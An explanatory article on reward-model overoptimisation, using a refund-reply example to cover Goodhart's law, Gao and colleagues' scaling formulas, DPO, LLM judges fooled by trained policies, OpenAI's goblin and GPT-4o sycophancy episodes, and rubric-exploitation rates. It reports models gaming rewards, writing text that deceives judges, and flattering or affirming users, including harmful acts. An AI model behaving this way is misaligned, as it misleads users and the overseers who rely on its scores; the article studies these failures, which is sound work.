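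Being on topic is also less sufficient for a reply than for a search result, because a searcher can skip an unhelpful passage and read the next, but the customer gets only one reply. "Your refund was due on 3 March" is true and on topic, but it doesn't answer "Where is it?" It deserves a 1 on the TREC scale, and the reply that explains the returned payment deserves a 3. A judge that gives related text a 2 halves the difference between their scores.

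The scale also has no grade for a useful clarifying question. If the customer had two refunds outstanding, the best reply might be "Which order is this about?" That reply contains no answer, so a judge that followed the definitions strictly would give it a 1 as well.

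## Why can quality fall while the score rises?

A scorer that agrees with people more often than chance gives better replies higher scores on average, so training against it should improve the policy at first. If training continues, quality can level off and then fall while the score keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

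### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured when the collapse comes and how large it is, neither of which the law specifies. They used their 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. For 100,000 pairs of replies to ordinary instructions, the reply that this model scored higher was always labelled as the preferred one. The researchers trained the smaller proxies on 90% of these pairs, then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-n in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others.

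One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which reply a small proxy (12 million parameters) ranked first as the number of replies grew.

| Replies drawn | Top reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

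The right answer had the highest proxy score among ten replies but not among a hundred, because the larger set included a wrong answer that the proxy scored much too highly.

Single questions give erratic results like these, but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score's gain over the starting policy, R, fitted these two formulas:

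$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation offsets that rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 replies, then found that it also held with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

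### Finding the peak

At the peak, a tiny increase in d leaves the gain unchanged, so the derivative of R is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

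Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. These are invented values, but they give a sense of scale.

| Replies drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first eight replies give roughly two thirds of the possible gain. Getting the remaining third takes 1,400 replies, 175 times as many, and each reply after that makes the result slightly worse.

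With made-up coefficients of 1 and 0.4, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats and the gain is 1.79.

The formulas also imply how far past the peak a developer can go before losing the whole gain. For best-of-n, R returns to zero at twice the peak distance. Reaching that point in the example would take about 200 billion replies per message, so in practice best-of-n loses only part of its gain. For reinforcement learning, R returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula still holds that far out, training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it takes to reach the peak would leave the policy no better than when it started.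 A developer couldn't detect this from the proxy score, because it rises on both sides of the peak.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore mainly delayed and softened the decline. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

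More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. The researchers had expected larger proxies to need fewer comparisons to beat chance. They caution that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted their result, so it may not hold elsewhere.

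The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

Their result for the KL penalty is more surprising, since developers use the penalty to prevent this kind of failure. At any given KL divergence, the policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than the one trained without it, but no better gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so a developer could get the same benefit by stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

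Early stopping helps only if the run would otherwise pass its peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories and varied the strength of a similar constraint. Their gold score was an Elo rating, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons. The weakest constraint produced the highest peak, 1,122 points, compared with 357 for the strongest. In those short runs, a strong constraint mostly prevented improvement.

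### Errors unrelated to quality

The simplest explanation for a gap between score and quality is random error in each score. The reply with the highest score is likely to be good, but also likely to have an error that raised its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart. The error must be unrelated to quality, but unlike a judge's noise between calls, it can be the same every time the scorer evaluates the reply.

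Gao and colleagues prove how much of a high score is real in the basic case. Let X be a reply's quality and Z an independent error, both following normal distributions. If the proxy score is X + Z = s, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 0.5 and both average zero, expected quality is 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the score. A reply that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 4. A developer who knew the variances could forecast quality accurately by reducing every score by a third. If the error had a variance of 9, only a tenth of each gain in score would be a gain in expected quality, but expected quality would still rise with the score, however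 far the optimisation went.

Ordinary random error can therefore explain disappointing gains but not an actual fall in quality. *Heavy-tailed* error, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can cause a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error produces only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if extreme values are sufficiently more common in the error than in quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

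Suppose a reward model scores replies accurately, except that a glitch adds a huge, unpredictable amount to the score of one reply in a thousand, regardless of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the highest-scoring reply is selected. With eight replies, a glitch is unlikely, and the selected reply's expected quality is 1.4. With 100, it is about 2.3, even though a glitched reply is now selected nearly one time in ten. With 5,000, a glitched reply is almost always selected, and because glitches are unrelated to quality, expected quality falls back almost to 0.

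A KL penalty may not prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its quality stays at the starting level. It can do so by writing a few vastly overrated replies and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, a reply might score 1,000 points too high and have a starting probability of 1 in 100,000. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 10 points and the KL divergence by only 0.06 nats.

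Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models and found no clear sign of them. For one of the models, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They point out that a bounded reward rules out this failure, so it shouldn't affect a judge that can only give marks from 0 to 9. However, their reassuring results for light-tailed error assume that the error is independent of quality, and they think this is probably false for real reward models.

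### Replies unlike the ones the scorer learned from

A scorer's errors can also grow because optimisation changes the replies so much that the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *extremal* Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply.

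Suppose the replies in the shop's preference data contain either one apology or none, and raters prefer those with one. A reward model could fit these choices perfectly by adding a point for every apology. The policy might then learn to apologise four times, which customers would find grovelling or insincere. No rater had seen a reply with four apologies, so the reward model had no data on where the benefit ended. Gao and colleagues say they have seen a similar problem with length, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

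They think this mechanism caused most of the fall in their experiments. They interpret the β term as a measure of it, and they think regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy from the start. The shape of the curves fits this account, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

A third type, *causal* Goodhart, occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If the shop's most experienced staff sign their replies with a first name, raters will tend to prefer signed replies, and the reward model may learn to reward the signature. A policy can then raise a poor reply's score by adding a name, without improving the reply. Gao and colleagues expect this type to look much like regressional error in their data.

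In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent pursues its own goal by exploiting the measure. The researchers thought their policies were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Policies have since learned to write text that misleads LLM judges, which is closer to adversarial Goodhart.

If unfamiliar replies cause the fall, one response is to collect new preferences as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate what this might be worth. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k stages add up to

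$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra gain over a single stage is βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The paper didn't test this experimentally.

### The same curve with other training methods

Some methods have no separate reward model to overoptimise. *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, trains the policy itself on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, with the loss

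$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from reward-model training, except that a reply's score is λ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply has become since training began. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from its starting point.

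In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, this win rate also rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a curve of the best-of-n type fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the fall.

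Rafailov and colleagues explain the result by showing that very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose one rater prefers refund reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated reply C. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the loss depends only on the ratio of their current probabilities. A policy that writes each of them half the time has the same loss as one that writes each 1% of the time and C the other 98%. Reply C could be anything, including nonsense. When the researchers trained small networks on a simplified version of this problem, the networks shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

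Raychev and colleagues extend the evidence to LLM judges. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare stories, then used the judges' choices to train story-writing policies with a form of DPO that generates new pairs throughout training. In one run, the gold rating rose to 803 points, then fell to 501 by the end. Policies trained with judges that wrote out their reasoning lost an average of 130 points between peak and finish, compared with 60 for judges that gave only a verdict. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the larger drop. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

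The three studies disagree about how the policy's size affects overoptimisation. In the first, size made little difference. In the DPO study, the smallest models overoptimised most, perhaps because the policy also serves as the reward model and a small network does this poorly. With reasoning judges, the largest policy declined earliest, peaking at about step 130, while one half its size peaked at about step 320. A developer who switches to a larger policy therefore can't assume that the old stopping point is still safe.

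### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The argument makes the simplifying assumption that the qualities of different replies are independent and normally distributed. The best of m replies is then about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and give no information about any others, so even a perfect use of the data can't beat picking the best of those 2M. A limit on KL divergence restricts the gain in the same way, because picking the best of n replies produces a KL divergence of about log n nats. The lower of the two limits determines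 the gain. The policy should therefore move further as the data grows, but only in proportion to log M. Beyond that point the data can't support further gains, and the risk of overoptimisation increases.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires multiplying log M by four, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

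To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by that model. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts. When the labels contained no noise, the square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in that score, though log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement with larger datasets may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. The experiments used no human preferences and did not train the policy.

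### When the gold score is also a model

All these studies used a model to produce the gold score, which is their main limitation. In the riddle example, the 6-billion-parameter gold model gave the wrong answer, "a pothole", 0.55 and the right answer, "a sponge", 0.48. A curve of gold scores would therefore count a move from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

The gold judge in the story-writing study has a different weakness. It was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories, but nobody had checked its judgments of stories by the trained policies. In one highly rated policy, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this repetition, though someone reading several stories would notice it immediately. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies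 trained with the two kinds of judge, it agreed with the gold judge on only 42 pairs, which is close to chance.

The proxy and the gold model may also share mistakes, as related judges can, and the experiment would then miss a decline that people would see. Gao and colleagues describe a further gap, between the labels and what people want, which their experiment leaves out. Raters sometimes choose replies that only appear to meet their aims, as when the raters in the OpenAI summary experiment preferred copied sentences. A gold model trained on such choices would learn the same mistake.

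## What has happened when models were rewarded for tone?

In the three cases below, developers or their users noticed a problem by reading the replies, whereas in the experiments on overoptimisation a model judged whether quality had fallen. OpenAI rewarded one model for a playful personality and another for replies that users liked, and the start-up NatureSelect rewarded a companion model for sounding human.

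### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT lets users pick a personality, and until March 2026 one option was Nerdy. Its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) described an enthusiastic mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also rewarded the model during training for writing in this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that reward taught its models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

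The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this very alarming at the time. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, staff found that the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

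A prompt that asks for playful language could account for some of this. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies without them. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in roughly half. The figure doesn't measure the size of the preference, but even a small one can matter in group-relative training.

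The comparison also can't show that the reward favoured the word itself. Replies that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that. Training would make the word more likely in either case. Swapping "goblin" for a duller word in otherwise identical replies would have separated the two explanations.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread to other conversations. The team tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions of goblins rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy replies, for instance, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. The same network produces both kinds of reply, so an update that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after another.

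Reusing the model's own writing then reinforced the habit. Developers often select replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. Some of the playful replies that scored well mentioned creatures, and once these became examples, a model could learn the habit from them without any reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

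OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it.

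This is good evidence that a reward for tone can teach a model an incidental feature, which can persist beyond the setting where the developer rewarded it. It is weaker evidence of harm, since OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming. The goblins were unusually easy to trace, because a program can count a word once someone suspects it. If the refund policy had learned to reassure every customer slightly too much, the shop would have no single word to search for.

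### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users *sycophancy*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

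OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

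This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the primary signal. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the shop never sent a refund. One reply politely corrects the customer, and another agrees with them. The scores below are invented.

| | Corrects the customer | Agrees with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User-feedback reward | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with 10% of the weight on feedback | 0.76 | 0.54 |
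| Total with 50% of the weight on feedback | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The accurate reply falls behind once feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight. Below that point it stays ahead, and adding feedback may improve the policy in other ways. OpenAI notes that the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but those tests would not have shown how the changes interacted.

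OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. However, the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the new version to earn good ratings, so they couldn't serve as a gold score.

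The best warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new version. Some of them thought this one felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Managers chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

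OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. A written aim has little effect on training if neither the reward nor the release tests give it enough weight.

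OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it had already said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities. A later failure of tone involved the Nerdy personality, which was part of a customisation feature of this kind.

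The causes are less certain here than in the goblin investigation. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several changes happened at once, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the feedback reward. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt that Sunday to counter the problem, so comparing the two prompts can't establish how much the original contributed. There is firmer evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still behave in ways its developer considers unacceptable a few days later.

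### Echo-N1 and the judge of human-like tone

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how NatureSelect trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model to be empathetic and to talk like a person. To train it to talk like a person, NatureSelect had a judge decide whether a human or a machine had written each reply. The reply earned a reward of 1 if the judge chose "human" and 0 otherwise.

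The team first prompted a leading general-purpose model to act as the judge. The reward kept rising, but the policy wrote strange text that fooled the judge. One example is a rambling speech about "secular morality" that calls the reader a hero and a light, then breaks down into repetitions of "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with 95 out of 100 confidence. The judge's instructions listed fragmented expression as a warning sign, but the judge used its written reasoning to excuse the repetition as overwhelming emotion and treated the imperfection as proof of authenticity.

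Zhang and colleagues collected such replies into a set of hard examples and tested several judges on it and on an ordinary test set. The table shows how often each judge was right.

| Judge | Ordinary test set | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge that reads only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
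| Trained judge that also reads the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on an evenly split test set, so the prompted judges could barely recognise human writing. The hard examples were all machine-written, so Gemini labelled 87.5% of them as human. This overstates its usual false-positive rate, because the team chose these examples for being able to deceive a judge.

The replacement was a language model that the team trained to write out its reasoning and then give the label. The version that read only the reply was by far the most accurate in the table, but it failed in training. The policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't make sense in the conversation, and the judge couldn't detect this because it didn't see the rest of the conversation. For example, "Ha, same here, I never sleep before an exam" sounds human whether or not the user has mentioned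 an exam.

The version of the judge that also read the conversation was the only one the team considered usable for training, even though it recognised less than a third of the hard examples. Those examples came from a policy that had learned to exploit a different judge. A new policy learns to exploit the judge it is trained against, so a judge's resistance to earlier tricks may not predict well which weaknesses the new policy will find. The paper doesn't explain why the judge recognised so few examples, and a judge that misses so many known failures could still cause problems in a longer training run.

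Reading the conversation helps a judge only if it learns to use it, so the team trained the judges on three kinds of data. Some examples were single lines without context, labelled as human or machine. Others were conversations between people in which a model had rewritten the last reply. For the rest, the team swapped the users' final messages between two conversations and left the replies in place.

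In the shop's case, a swap might place the reply "We sent it again this morning" after the question "Do you sell gift cards?" A person wrote the reply and its wording is still natural, so a judge that relies on style would miss the mismatch. Training on shuffled pairs like this one therefore trains a judge of tone to check whether the reply fits the message as well.

A second reward, for empathy, went wrong in a better-known way, by rewarding longer replies. The team trained two scorers on the same preference data: WorldPM, a conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning. WorldPM did better on both test sets, with 98.0% against 93.3% on familiar data and 78.3% against 69.0% on replies from an unfamiliar source, although the judge was counted as correct only if it chose the better reply in both orders of presentation. When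 WorldPM was used in training, the policy's replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few steps. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the preference data, where the better replies were usually longer too.

Scoring each reply against a fixed reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing WorldPM's graded scores with a simple win or loss also delayed it. The reasoning judge already worked this way, and its reward rose steadily with no sudden jump.

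The reported gains need more caution than the reported failures because the developer designed and ran most of the tests. In the main test, a language model played the user in 30 emotional scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the replies. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 scenarios, its base model in none, and a larger commercial companion model, Doubao 1.5 Character, in 4. But Gemini had also written the reference replies for the empathy reward and helped produce the empathy judge's training data, and it came first in the final ranking. Some of Echo-N1's improvement may therefore come from writing more like Gemini.

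The improvement was more modest on CharacterEval, a public benchmark. The human-likeness score rose from 2.85 for the base model to 3.08 after supervised fine-tuning and 3.12 after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came before the model received any reward. The final model also scored lower than the base model on the developer's own test of memory and common sense, at about 35% compared with 45%. Fine-tuning had pushed the score even lower, and reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

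### When people prefer agreement

NatureSelect's remedy was to make its judge more like a human judge. This assumes that people's ratings reward the right thing, and the GPT-4o update gives some reason to doubt that. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined the question.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used only posts where the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. An LLM judge, which they had checked against human raters, labelled the replies.

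On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For the requests for advice, they did so 48% more often than people, who affirmed the user in 39% of replies. The models also affirmed 51% of the Reddit authors and 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, since the Reddit community's rate was zero and no rate can be 49% higher than zero.

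The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

The endorsing replies increased people's sense of being in the right by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes and by 25% in the real ones. They reduced willingness to apologise or put things right by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. When people wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsing ones.

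Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. A reward model fitted to such ratings would score endorsing replies higher, and a policy trained against it would shift toward endorsement from the first step. If the gold score came from the same people's ratings, it would rise too, and the developer would see no sign of a problem.

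The result applies most directly to feedback from users, such as the thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o, because the participants were rating advice about their own conduct. Outsiders may rate the same advice lower, since the Reddit community had condemned the behaviour in all four of the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training for user satisfaction has already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't train any models to test this.

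One of the experiments separated endorsement from tone. Its 804 participants read replies that were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, each in an endorsing and a disapproving version. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer therefore couldn't expect to fix a model that agrees with everyone by asking it for a drier tone. The result also suggests that a correction can be warm without becoming less effective, at least when a researcher has fixed the content in advance.

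The study included only participants from the United States, and the researchers measured intentions immediately after a single conversation. They had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, some of the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of being told off as well as a liking for praise.

### What training for warmth did to accuracy

Tone and accuracy are harder to separate when the model chooses the content. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and then tested their factual accuracy (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*). They used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or judge, so the warmer tone reduced accuracy without any reward hacking.

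The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained the five models, which ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to reproduce the rewritten replies. Each trained model and its original version answered the same questions.

| Test | Average rise in errors, in percentage points |
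|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, which is substantial for models whose original rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for any of the four tests.

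The gap in error rate between the warm and original models varied widely with what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when it expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the message also expressed emotion.

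Several checks suggest that warmth caused the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, so they had not become less capable overall. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap in error rates to 6.99 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar effect to warmth training, but a smaller and less consistent one.

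The definition of warmth may account for part of the result. The rewrites were meant to add empathy, informality and inclusive pronouns, but also "validating language", which is close to agreement. GPT-4o was told to keep the facts intact, but the researchers checked only 50 of its rewrites. If some of them softened corrections, the models could have learned to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining emotion, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice.

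Complaints that combine distress with a false belief are not rare. A customer might write "I'm so upset, you never sent my refund" when the shop did send it, and a policy trained for warmth might apologise for a mistake the shop didn't make. Tests with calm, neutral questions would understate this risk. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They didn't try either approach, and it is still unknown whether a model trained this way can stay both warm and accurate.

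## Do detailed rubrics, stronger judges or training safeguards prevent gaming?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, which requires a score with several parts. A rubric provides one, but a policy can raise its rubric score without writing better replies. Mahmoud and colleagues measured two ways this happens. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or the reply may meet more criteria but be worse overall.

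### Credit for criteria the reply doesn't meet

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The panel's grades served as the gold score.

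To separate progress from false credit, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits a refund reply for saying where the refund is (weight 5), acknowledging that the customer has had to get in touch again (2) and matching the register (2). If the panel rejects only the first of these, the rate is 5/9, or 56%.

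| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

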